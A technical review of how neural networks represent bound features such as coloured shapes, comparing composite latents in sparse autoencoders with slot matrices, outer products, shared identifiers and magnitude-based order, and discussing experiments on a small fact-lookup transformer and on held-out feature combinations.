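# Alternatives to composite latents for representing bound features in neural networks

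## Binding, sparse dictionaries and composite latents

Binding, in the study of neural networks, is the information about which attribute belongs to which entity, or which entity fills which role. Rosenblatt noticed in 1961 that neural networks have trouble with it. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a red apple and a green pear. A representation built from separate colour and shape features is in the same state for this pair as for a green apple and a red pear, because the two pairs differ only in which colour goes with which shape. This failure is called the superposition catastrophe.

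The problem recurs in interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute. Much of this work relies on the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features. Such a list does not record which colour goes with which shape. The autoencoder can keep the pairing by giving each combination, such as "red square", its own unit, but the number of units then grows with the number of possible pairs, and a pair that never appeared in training gets none. These limits have drawn interest to dictionaries with more structure, which use features of several dimensions, quadratic functions of the activation, products of roles and fillers, or separate components for the pairing alone. Most of their inventors had other aims, usually to do with geometry, so it is not obvious that any of them does better on binding.

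### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at some point while it processes an input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers usually study the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the sum as its input and adds its output back. Rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect individual coordinates of an activation to be meaningful, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

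A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present: z = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ ≥ 0 is its strength and b is a constant. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) give this formula in *Beyond a Bag of Features* and note that there are far more features than dimensions. The directions therefore cannot all be orthogonal, so there is some interference between features. The hypothesis also does not specify the directions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one has to estimate them in a trained network.

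The sparse autoencoder is a way of estimating them. Its encoder turns an activation z into a longer vector f = σ(Ez + e), where E is a learned matrix, e a learned offset, and σ a function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder turns f back into an approximation of the activation, ẑ = Df + d. The columns of D are the dictionary. A latent is one unit of it, an entry of f with its column, and the hope is that each latent stands for one feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the loss as

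‖z − ẑ‖² + λS(f),

plus, in some designs, a term that revives unused latents. S penalises codes with much activity, commonly by adding up the entries of f, and a larger λ buys a sparser code at the price of a worse reconstruction. With that penalty one also has to fix the columns of D at length one. Otherwise training could shrink the coefficients and stretch the columns, and the penalty would fall with no gain in sparsity. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. In every version the decoder just adds columns together, with no structure among them, and a dictionary of that kind is a flat dictionary.

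Two other common tools are linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. If it predicts well, the information is what *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) calls linearly accessible, though the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. As *MURANO* (2026) describes the method, one takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it at the corresponding place in a run on another input, and measures how the output changes.

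### One sum for two scenes

Let red, blue, square and circle be four feature vectors. If a network represents a scene by adding up the features in it, the scene with a red square and a blue circle gives

(red + square) + (blue + circle),

and the scene with a red circle and a blue square gives

(red + circle) + (blue + square).

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that adding feature vectors gives the same result for a duck perched on a capybara as for a capybara perched on a duck.

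A composite latent represents a combination of features, such as a coloured shape, with its own direction. If the four coloured shapes have directions RS, RC, BS and BC, the first scene becomes RS + BC and the second RC + BS, and these sums generally differ. But if each direction is just the sum of its colour and shape directions, such as RS = red + square, both scenes again have the same vector. The scenes differ only if RS − RC − BS + BC is not zero, which requires the directions for the combinations to contain something beyond the sum of their parts.

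Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes the same two options with examples from the neuroscientist Thorpe. A "local" code has one neuron for every pair of colour and shape, and it can represent any set of objects, such as a red circle and a blue square. A compositional code has separate neurons for colours and shapes, so it needs fewer neurons and can be understood part by part. From here on, we call a code factored if it builds each combination from reusable parts, so that an unseen combination needs no new latent. Ideally, a code would be factored and also preserve binding, but the compositional code loses the binding when there is more than one object, and the local code is not factored.

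### Binding in bits

How much binding does a representation hold? Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, answer with two lists. The feature code F records, for every feature of interest, whether it is present somewhere in the scene. The object code O records, for every possible object, whether that object is present, where an object is a particular combination of features. Let Z be the representation. Binding information conditional on the feature code is I(O;Z|F), the information that Z gives about the objects beyond what the list of features already gives. Since O determines F, the chain rule for information turns this into a difference,

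I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z) − H(F) + H(F|Z),

where H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose the two scenes are equally likely. All four features are present in both, so F never varies, and H(F) and H(F|Z) are zero. There are two possible object codes, so H(O) is 1 bit. With the plain sum, Z is the same vector for both scenes, so H(O|Z) is also 1 bit and the total is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 bits. If composite directions that meet the condition above are used instead, Z identifies the scene, so H(O|Z) falls to zero and the total is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit.

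If a scene has only one object, and "red" and "square" are on the list of features, then the object is a red square. F determines O, so under this definition the conditional binding information is zero for any representation. A latent for "red square" in a dictionary learned from single objects is therefore not evidence of binding.

A dictionary's encoder computes its code from the activation alone, and computation cannot add information about the scene, so I(O;f(Z)|F) cannot exceed I(O;Z|F). If the activation is the plain sum, no dictionary can recover the pairing, whatever its size or design. Any dictionary that reconstructs the activation exactly preserves all the binding information in it. Dictionaries can differ in how much of this information they lose, but they differ mainly in the form they give it, and therefore in how easily one can read, edit and reuse it.

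Measurements by Huang and colleagues suggest that form matters a great deal in practice. They drew images of 18 objects each, using 8 colours and 8 shapes, and trained probes on the summary vector that DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, computes for a whole image. In their test set, 32.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects remained once the features were known. A linear probe recovered 0.3 of those bits. A quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the vector together, recovered 12.5, and a deep network recovered 13.9. When Huang and colleagues made the quadratic probes share weights, so that "red square" and "red circle" had the same red part, the loss rose by only 2.4 bits. Much of the binding in that vector thus seems to have the form of a product between a colour projection and a shape projection. Most of the information missing from the summary vector was elsewhere in the network,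 since a probe that could attend over the vectors for all the image patches recovered 31.0 bits.

The estimate of I(O;Z) is a lower bound, because a probe's loss can only overestimate the uncertainty about the objects. The conditional figure is the difference between two such estimates, so it could be too high or too low. The paper also stresses that it measured what a probe can decode, which the network may not use.

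### Why a sparsity penalty favours composite latents

Composite latents appear even when there is nothing to bind. In the standard example, from Leask and colleagues, each input is a single coloured shape, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe every input with two of them active, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine, one per coloured shape, needs only one active. Once the dictionary has room for the nine, the sparsity penalty in training pushes towards them, even if colour and shape are statistically independent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the argument for "red triangle", emphasising factors that often occur together.

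To calculate the size of the incentive, let red and square be orthogonal unit vectors, both present at strength a. Separate latents need two coefficients of a, so a penalty that sums the coefficients comes to 2a. One latent pointing along (red + square)/√2 reconstructs the activation equally well with a single coefficient of √2a, about 1.41a, which reduces the penalty by 29 per cent. If red has strength a and square has a smaller strength b, the best code uses the composite latent for the common part and the red latent for the remainder. The total is then about a + 0.41b, which is still less than a + b. With this penalty, adding a composite latent therefore lowers the total whenever both features are present. But the composite's direction is only the sum of the two feature directions, so it does not help distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

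A good reply to this is that a latent is "composite" only relative to the features the experimenter chose, and the data may not reflect that choice. If the toy model is drawn in a plane, with red to the right, blue to the left, square up and circle down, then inputs with one colour and one shape at equal strength all lie on the two diagonals. None lie on the horizontal and vertical axes from which the experimenter built the data. Someone who had started from four coloured shapes as the basic features would have produced the same dataset. An autoencoder that returns the diagonals has therefore described its data correctly, and it is hard to see what else it should have done. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general principle that reconstruction alone leaves the choice of axes largely arbitrary, and that sparsity in the data is needed to single out one set of coordinates.

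For that dataset the reply seems right. It is weaker where colours sometimes occur without shapes, as they surely do in ordinary text, because some of the data then lie on the axes. With four latents and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the axes give a lower average loss than the diagonals once a little more than a fifth of the inputs contain a single feature. A dictionary with eight latents has room for both the axes and the diagonals, and by the arithmetic above, including both lowers the loss further. In any case, whether "red" is a real unit for the network depends on whether the network itself reuses it, which the training loss does not measure.

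The mixtures found depend on the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary can contain fewer composites. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example with three underlying features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every cat and every dog is also a pet. With one latent, the dictionary holds a blend of all three features. With two, one latent is an even mixture of "pet" and "cat", and no latent is active on both cats and dogs. With three, each feature has its own latent.

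Results from real language models are less clear-cut than either example. Bolik and colleagues first checked, on synthetic activations, that a wide enough autoencoder behaves like a list of properties: the latents active for two features together were close to the union of those active for each alone. Then they took prompts such as "This is a shovel" and put adjectives before the noun. Typically, between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's latents switched off, and more did so as adjectives were added. If the latents were a list of properties, one would expect the noun to keep them and perhaps gain a few, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. One explanation is that a specific latent such as "yellow shovel" replaces the general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the losses, since autoencoders designed to prevent such replacement showed broadly the same losses. The result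 counts against reading the active latents as a list of properties, but it does not establish that composite latents are the reason.

### Meta-autoencoders

If a latent for "red square" is a blend of a colour direction and a shape direction, it should be possible to recover those directions from it. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-autoencoder, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder columns of the first. The first had 49,152 latents for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. The second reconstructed each latent's decoder direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents", and accounted for 55.47 per cent of the variance in those directions. A latent for Albert Einstein was decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German and words that begin with a capital E. As a check, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents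 and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

One can also try to prevent the blending. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same test to a nested design, in which smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones and each must reconstruct the activation by itself. Meta-autoencoders explained 42 per cent of the variance in the nested design's directions, against 55 per cent for an ordinary design of the same size. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained the two autoencoders together and penalised the main one for every direction that the other could easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 Large this lowered the average co-occurrence of latents by 7.5 per cent and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6 per cent. Reconstruction was slightly worse. Substituting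 it for the real activation raised the language model's loss by 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder.

This evidence shows that many latents have parts, but it doesn't test binding. Einstein is one entity, and the clearest cases in Levinson are words with several senses, such as "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". Splitting latents cleanly into parts is even in tension with using them for binding. Suppose a meta-autoencoder split the four latents for coloured shapes exactly into colour plus shape, with equal weights. Those four directions would then be purely additive and couldn't distinguish the two scenes. Any binding information in a composite direction must therefore be in the part that such a split leaves out, where it is mixed with ordinary reconstruction error.

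### Three ways to hold binding in vectors

Composite directions with nothing in common are the crudest solution. Wattenberg and Viégas survey more economical ones, of which three matter most for dictionaries.

A network can multiply each item by a different matrix before adding them. To store the ordered pair (x, y), it computes r = Ax + By. A and B are slot matrices, which mark each item's role. A role is a place in a structure, such as "first object" or "subject of the sentence", and the item that occupies it is the filler. If the red object is in the first slot, the two scenes become A(red + square) + B(blue + circle) and A(red + circle) + B(blue + square). Their difference is (A − B)(square − circle), which is zero only if A and B map square − circle to the same vector. If A and B are random rotations, then A·red is nearly orthogonal to B·red, and the inner product of r with A·red shows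 whether the first object is red. The code is factored, since both slots use the same four feature vectors. However, a flat dictionary cannot represent the matrices, and Wattenberg and Viégas expect it to list "red in the first slot" and "red in the second slot" as two separate latents.

The outer product xyᵀ binds x and y in a table that contains each entry of x multiplied by each entry of y. The first scene becomes red·squareᵀ + blue·circleᵀ, the second red·circleᵀ + blue·squareᵀ, and they differ by (red − blue)(square − circle)ᵀ. To find the colour of the square, one multiplies the scene's table by the vector for square. For the first scene, this gives exactly red if the shape vectors are orthogonal and of length one. A table for vectors of length n has n² entries, so a network would have to compress it to fit it into an activation. There are also up to m² products of m features, and a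 flat dictionary treats each product as a separate direction. Composite latents that look unrelated could therefore be the flat description of a simple factored structure, and Wattenberg and Viégas hope for methods that would do the factoring automatically.

Shared identifiers work like the keys that link records in a database. Each token's vector contains a tag, and two tokens belong together if their tags match. Formally, tokens with vectors t₁ and t₂ are bound when A_id·t₁ ≈ A_id·t₂ for some fixed matrix A_id. In the first scene, "red" and "square" share one tag and "blue" and "circle" share another; in the second, "red" and "circle" match. Such a tag is a binding component, a part of the activation that encodes which items go together but not what they are. Studies of language models have found evidence of such tags. They are difficult for dictionary learning because the tags may be arbitrary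 and only the match between them is meaningful, so a measurement on one token can miss binding that is clear from comparing two. The tags also depend on the tokens having separate vectors. If these are summed into one vector, both scenes contain the same four features and each tag twice, so the pairing is lost.

### What to ask of a proposed structure

In the example, the binding is decodable if a probe on the code can tell the two scenes apart. In richer data, the probe must recover a good share of the available bits. The kind of probe needed matters, as the gap between 0.3 and 12.5 bits shows. Composite latents do well on decodability, provided that their directions are not merely additive.

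A probe can succeed even if the code is not factored. Olah observes that a linear probe would readily predict "red" from a code with one neuron per coloured shape, although it would be odd to say that the code has a red feature. To show that the code is factored, one has to check that the same part of it represents "red" whatever the shape.

Researchers can test whether changing the code changes behaviour by swapping the pairing in the code, decoding it, and patching the result into the network. If the network was using that binding, its output should change, for example from "red square" to "red circle", and everything else should stay the same.

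Another test is whether the code extends to held-out combinations, which are pairings of known features that were absent from training. Greff and colleagues require this of any representation of objects, since people have no difficulty with objects whose combination of properties is new to them. Composite latents are weakest on this test. A dictionary trained without red squares has no latent for them, whereas a factored code should not need one.

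## What a standard sparse autoencoder recovers from a known binding circuit

Before comparing structured dictionaries with flat ones, we need to know how well a flat dictionary handles binding. This is easiest to measure in a network whose mechanism researchers already understand. In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas predicted what dictionary learning would find if a network used slot matrices, outer products or shared identifiers. We can check some of these predictions against later experiments on small transformers and synthetic data.

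### Echo features, products and identifiers

If a vector x is the sum of a few feature vectors from a list v₁, …, vₘ, each present independently with probability 1/m, a capable algorithm will find the m vectors given enough samples. Suppose the network instead stores an ordered pair as z = x + Ay, where x and y are independent draws of this kind and the slot matrix A is a random rotation. In a space of many dimensions, the rotated vectors Av₁, …, Avₘ are nearly orthogonal to the originals. A sample of z therefore looks like a sparse sum of 2m unrelated vectors, each present with probability 1/m, and a dictionary trained on such samples will have 2m latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items gives three copies of each feature, and nested structures such as trees can give more.

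An echo feature yields a role-specific latent, a latent for one filler in one role, such as "red in the first slot". These latents preserve binding. If the red object is in the first slot, "square in the first slot" is active for the red square and "circle in the first slot" for the red circle, so a probe can tell the two scenes apart. The latents also represent new pairings, provided that each filler has occurred in each slot during training. But nothing in the dictionary indicates that "red in the first slot" and "red in the second slot" are both red, and the duplication grows with the number of roles.

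Outer products are worse. Let π be the linear map that compresses the table xyᵀ to the size of an activation. If x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, then linearity gives

π(xyᵀ) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ),

so every pair of features has its own direction, and there are up to m² of them. With 1,000 features, two slots would produce 2,000 latents and products up to a million. These are composite latents, and many would be too rare to find. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for the dictionary while "inspiring architecture" is not. They also mention an existing dictionary with one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in writing about poetry, but none for prepositions in general.

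If a circuit binds features by giving them a shared identifier, a sparse autoencoder may find nothing to recover. Dictionary learning depends on directions that recur across many inputs, and arbitrary identifiers need not recur. If they do not cluster, no latent will have a stable meaning. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information that a network holds in a form the usual search methods miss.

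Echo features could also mislead people who use a dictionary to steer a model. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁, and suppose toxic content has the direction v. After this layer, toxicity in the current token lies along v and toxicity in the previous token lies along Av. If the last word of each prompt is harmless, a probe trained on that word would find only Av. Subtracting Av might then do little if later layers respond mainly to v. All of these arguments assume idealised conditions, and Wattenberg and Viégas call them conjectural. They propose checking for echo features by looking for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant latents.

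### A circuit that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) reports the most direct test so far. The team trained a small transformer to look up facts, worked out how it does so, and then trained sparse autoencoders on it. One team member gives the details in *Investigating Relational Composition*. Bussmann and Leask, who helped develop the meta-autoencoders described earlier, mentored the project.

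The transformer has two layers with two attention heads each, and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. An attention head copies information between tokens. It compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Each prompt contains five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, as in "Alice lives-in Paris ,". The prompt ends with a relation, an entity and a question mark, and the model must produce the matching second entity. The question reverses the order of entity and relation used in the facts, because otherwise the model might just find an earlier copy of the same sequence and repeat what followed. After 16 million training samples the model made no errors on the validation and test sets. The measurements below come from 8,000 held-out prompts.

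In the first layer, the two heads gather different parts of each fact at its comma. A linear probe on one head's output decodes the first entity and the relation with 100 per cent accuracy, but never the second entity. A probe on the other head's output decodes the second entity with 100 per cent accuracy. Before this layer, probe accuracy for the second entity at the comma is 1.13 per cent, roughly chance among 100 possible answers. The layer therefore gives each comma an address, made of the first entity and the relation, and a separate payload, which is the answer.

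The network could have learned an arbitrary address for every pair of entity and relation, or it could build the address from parts. To find out, the team averaged the address head's output over all occurrences of each of the 1,000 pairs, and compared the averages with the formula

address(e, r) ≈ μ + uₑ + vᵣ,

where μ is a mean shared by all pairs, uₑ depends only on the entity and vᵣ only on the relation. This accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variance between the 1,000 averages. (It leaves out any variation between different occurrences of the same pair, which the averaging removes.) The cosine similarity between actual and predicted addresses is 0.9996 on average and 0.9921 at worst, though the shared mean pushes these figures up.

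So the address is a plain sum, which cannot distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a red circle and a blue square. This causes no trouble here because the network stores each fact at a different comma, in a separate vector. Under the definition of Huang and colleagues, a single comma's vector holds no conditional binding information, since a list with one subject, one relation and one answer already determines the fact. The vector does have to mark which entity is the subject and which is the answer. The two heads write through different output matrices, which can serve as slot matrices. If the same names occur in both roles, we would expect echo features, with one latent for Alice as subject and another for Alice as answer.

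The second layer retrieves the answer. The address head has already collected the queried entity and relation at the question mark, and a second-layer head compares the resulting query with the key at each comma. The payload at the highest-scoring comma then passes to the output. If the query, like the key, is a sum of an entity part and a relation part, the comparison adds an entity match and a relation match, plus some cross terms. A fact about the right entity but the wrong relation gets one match, and the right fact gets both, so the network doesn't need a special vector for the pair. In every test prompt, both second-layer heads gave the correct comma the highest score, with average leads of 103.2 and 102.5 over the best wrong comma. Combining one head's queries with the other head's keys gave the correct comma the highest score only about as often as chance would predict.

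Probes and match scores are only correlational, so the team also intervened. They put an address that matched the question on the comma of a wrong fact. This made the model uncertain between the two answers, as expected when two facts share an address. When they also corrupted the address of the right fact, the model switched to the wrong answer. The logit difference (the wrong answer's raw score minus the right answer's) went from −24.46 to +24.49 on average. The address therefore controls which payload the model reads.

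### Which latents the autoencoder learned

The team trained one autoencoder on the output of the address head and another on the residual stream after the first layer, which contains address and payload together. Each had 1,024 latents and used the BatchTopK design, which keeps only the largest latent activations across each batch of inputs, here an average of eight per input. The reconstructions explained 99.9 per cent of the variance at the address head and 99.7 per cent in the residual stream. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the model keeps its full accuracy when it runs on the reconstructions.

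To see what individual latents represent, the team used the F1 score, which *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) defines for this purpose. For the class of facts about Alice, a latent's precision is the share of its activations that fall on those facts, and its recall is the share of those facts on which it is active. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it equals 1 only if the latent is active on exactly those facts. Best-F1 is the highest F1 score that any latent achieves for each class, averaged over the classes.

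At the address head, best-F1 was 0.585 for the entity and 0.778 for the relation. In the residual stream, it was 0.958 for the payload but only 0.195 for the joint address, the full pair of entity and relation. A linear probe on the same residual stream identified the joint address with 100 per cent accuracy. *Investigating Relational Composition* presents this as a small example, though not a full demonstration, of the dark-matter concern, since the network uses relational information that does not show up as a small set of clean latents.

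The joint score is weak evidence for that reading. If the address is the sum of an entity part and a relation part, the ideal dictionary has one latent for each entity and one for each relation, but none for pairs. This dictionary would also score low on the joint address. There were 100 possible answers, and if the first entity comes from the same 100 names, the 1,000 pairs imply ten relations. The best available latent for the pair "Alice, lives-in" is then the one for Alice. It is active on every fact with that pair, so its recall is 1, but if the ten relations are equally common, only a tenth of its activations involve "lives-in", so its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18. The trained autoencoder scored slightly higher, at 0.195.

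| Dictionary | Entity | Relation | Joint address |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per entity and per relation (calculated) | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| One latent per pair (calculated) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Trained autoencoders (entity and relation at the address head, joint address in the residual stream) | 0.585 | 0.778 | 0.195 |

The entity and relation scores rule out a purely composite dictionary at the address head, even though 1,024 latents would have been enough for one. A high joint score would have been more worrying than a low one, because it would have meant that the autoencoder used about 1,000 composite latents to represent something the network builds from 110 parts.

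Nor is the contrast with the probe a fair one. A linear probe for 1,000 pairs computes 1,000 scores and picks the largest. The score for a pair can simply be the entity's score plus the relation's score, so the probe can be perfect although no direction stands for the pair as such. The same kind of probe would also work on the latents. The decoder is linear, and for any weight vector w,

wᵀ(Df + d) = (Dᵀw)ᵀf + wᵀd,

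which means that whatever a linear probe can read from the reconstruction, another linear probe can read from the code f. Since the model still answers every question when it runs on the reconstructions, the joint address is very likely linearly decodable from the latents taken together. It just isn't in any one of them.

The real shortfall is in the factor scores, which would be 1 for an ideal dictionary. Relation and entity scores are not directly comparable, because a latent that was always active would score 0.18 for a relation but only 0.02 for an entity. An average F1 also doesn't show what went wrong. For example, an average of 0.57 could mean that the dictionary has moved partway towards composite latents, such as one that is active for Alice with only four of the ten relations. It could also mean that the dictionary has blended unrelated entities, with some latents responding to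 two names (0.67) and others to three (0.5). Reporting precision and recall separately would distinguish these cases.

The sparsity setting may be partly responsible. An additive address needs two active latents, plus a third for the payload in the residual stream, but the autoencoder could use eight, and its loss did not favour using fewer. Sparsity therefore does little to determine the axes. However, the autoencoder recovered the payload almost perfectly under the same setting. Makelov and colleagues observed that autoencoders tend to favour features of larger magnitude, so perhaps the payload vectors were longer than the address vectors. Both explanations are guesses, and training with two or three active latents would test the first.

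Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier toy experiment on data of the same form in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, drawing one feature from each of two sets for every input. With two features in each set, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty learned the four pairs instead of the four features, and largely still did so when three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature. Anders and colleagues expected the effect to disappear with larger sets, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features and each pair becomes rare. The fact circuit, with sets of perhaps 100 and ten, partly supports this expectation, but it is not a clean test because BatchTopK has no penalty of the kind that favoured pairs in the smaller experiment.

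Single-latent scores may also be too strict if the goal is to edit the model. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They approximated the outputs of the relevant attention heads as a mean plus three vectors, which represent the name that should come next, the repeated name and the order of the two names. This is the same additive form as the address, but in a model trained on ordinary text. They then tested whether editing an autoencoder's latents could change one of these attributes as effectively as editing the known vectors. Some designs trained on the task's own sentences came close, although the autoencoders often split one concept over many latents. An autoencoder with mediocre F1 scores might therefore still allow precise edits. For the fact circuit, the patches described above replaced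 the address head's raw output, so they do not test whether editing latents could redirect the model.

### Order stored as magnitude

A network can also mark order without any new directions. *Order by Scale* (2025) presents a small attention-only transformer that represents an ordered pair as a weighted sum, αx + βy, in which the relative size of the two weights indicates the order. Wattenberg and Viégas had not listed this among their mechanisms, but one can treat it as slot matrices of an especially simple kind, with A = αI and B = βI, where I is the identity matrix. If the red object comes first, the two scenes become

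α(red + square) + β(blue + circle) and α(red + circle) + β(blue + square),

and they differ by (α − β)(square − circle). The scenes are therefore distinct whenever the weights are. Yet there are no echo features, because αv and βv point in the same direction. A flat dictionary needs only m latents, and a new pairing needs no new latent.

The drawback is that the same four latents are active for both scenes and differ only in strength, so a list of active latents doesn't preserve the order. The scheme also becomes ambiguous if features vary in strength for other reasons, since a vivid colour in second place could look like a pale one in first place. So far the scheme has been found in a deliberately constrained toy model, and searching for it in large language models is future work.

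*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) follows up by training autoencoders on this toy model, whose task is to copy an ordered pair of tokens. In one autoencoder, a single latent's value had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98 per cent of latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling this latent made the model swap 49.8 per cent of all outputs, and 77.8 per cent of those where the latent was active. If scaling means multiplication, it cannot change a latent at zero, so the two percentages imply that the latent was active about 64 per cent of the time.

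It is surprising that one latent can do this. In a pure weighted sum, exchanging x and y moves the activation along x − y, which differs for every pair, whereas a latent always moves it along the same direction. So the activation probably contains something else that varies with attention, which could be position information. If each token's vector includes a term for its position, p₁ or p₂, the weighted sum also contains αp₁ + βp₂, and changing the weights moves the activation along p₁ − p₂ whatever the tokens are. A latent for that direction would be close to a binding component, since it would depend on which slot has the greater weight and not on the contents. This is conjecture, but it is easy to check by comparing the latent's decoder column with the position vectors.

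The swap is stronger evidence about binding than an F1 score because it changes behaviour through the dictionary's own code. The evidence is still incomplete, since about half of the outputs did not swap and the figures are for one latent in one autoencoder.

### Combinations absent from training

The fact-circuit experiment scored its autoencoders on new prompts, but their millions of training samples presumably included all 1,000 pairs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tests held-out combinations directly. Its data are synthetic activations y = Az, where A is a random matrix with one column per feature and z lists the strengths of the features. At most k features are present at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and there are more features than dimensions. The first feature occurs only with features from the first half of the list in training, and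 only with features from the second half in the test set. Every feature in the test set therefore also appears in training, and only the combinations involving the first feature are new.

A sparse autoencoder computes its code in a single pass, with an encoder fitted to the training data. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate problem for each input,

minimise over h: ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

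where W is the dictionary, h the code and ‖h‖₁ the sum of its absolute entries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA, which repeatedly adjusts the code to reduce the error and then shrinks every entry towards zero. The calculation depends only on the input, the dictionary and λ. If the dictionary is right, an unseen combination should be no harder than a familiar one.

They gave FISTA the true matrix A to test whether the task was possible at all. On unseen combinations, a classifier on the resulting codes could tell whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5 with about 97 per cent accuracy, for every number of features from 50 to 10,000. The codes also matched the true strengths well, with a mean correlation coefficient of at least 0.83. This measure pairs each latent with one true feature and averages the correlations, so 1 is perfect. A flat code is therefore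 adequate for these data, and crowding many features into few dimensions does not make new combinations unrecoverable.

The autoencoders did much worse, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was mainly responsible. They kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the encoder's own output. This should have raised the scores substantially if the encoder were the main problem, but the mean correlation coefficient was between about 0.15 and 0.4 in all three cases. A method that alternates between solving for codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary reached between 0.75 and 0.95. The value of λ made only a modest difference. With 5,000 features and the best setting, FISTA on a frozen dictionary scored about 0.4 for some designs, compared with about 0.25 for the autoencoder's own encoder, but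 this was still far below the result with the true matrix.

The learned dictionaries also point to this cause. With 100 features, the columns learned by the alternating method had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the true ones, while most autoencoders levelled off lower. Correcting the lengths of the columns changed nothing, so the error was in their directions. More data did not help the autoencoders much. The alternating method reached 0.98 with 1,000 samples, whereas two of the autoencoder designs stayed at around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000, and a third got worse. The abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes the failure to dictionary learning.

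The TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of active latents, was an important exception. It had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true columns at 100 features, and scored about 0.87 on unseen combinations without FISTA. BatchTopK, the design used on the fact circuit, is closely related. According to the main discussion, TopK's advantage disappears as the number of features grows, although the caption of one appendix figure gives its cosine similarity as above 0.9 at every size. The alternating method does not scale well either. At 5,000 features, its columns had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and at 10,000 its mean correlation coefficient had fallen to about 0.3. At that size, however, it did about equally badly on familiar and unseen combinations, so the problem was not specific to new pairings.

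The encoder also causes some of the failure. In a small version of the problem with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a larger encoder on two of the three possible pairs. It recovered those pairs almost perfectly, but it assigned every example of the third pair to one of the pairs it had seen. Because it recovered all three features on familiar inputs, its dictionary columns are very unlikely to be badly wrong, so the encoder seems to have caused the error in this small case. The evidence that the dictionary is at fault is strongest in the larger problems.

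It is unknown how far this carries over to language models. In text classification with activations from Gemma-2-2B, probes averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy on the alternating method's codes, 94.6 per cent on a TopK autoencoder's codes and 95.6 per cent on the raw activations. But the test texts contained no deliberately withheld combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of natural-language concepts.

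The experiment also doesn't test binding in the strict sense, because its inputs are lists of features with no roles or objects to pair them with. But it shows that an autoencoder can fail on held-out combinations even when the data are purely additive and a flat dictionary would suffice. If a structured dictionary beats a standard autoencoder on held-out combinations, the structure may not be the reason, because training a flat dictionary better can produce a similar gain. A comparison should therefore include a flat dictionary trained by the alternating method, at least at sizes where that method works.

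The frozen-dictionary test would also be easy to run on the fact circuit. Averaging gives the vectors uₑ and vᵣ, up to a shared offset, so one could compare them with the autoencoder's columns and rerun the sparse inference with each set. If the known vectors gave clean entity and relation codes and the learned columns did not, the scores of 0.585 and 0.778 would be due to the learned dictionary.

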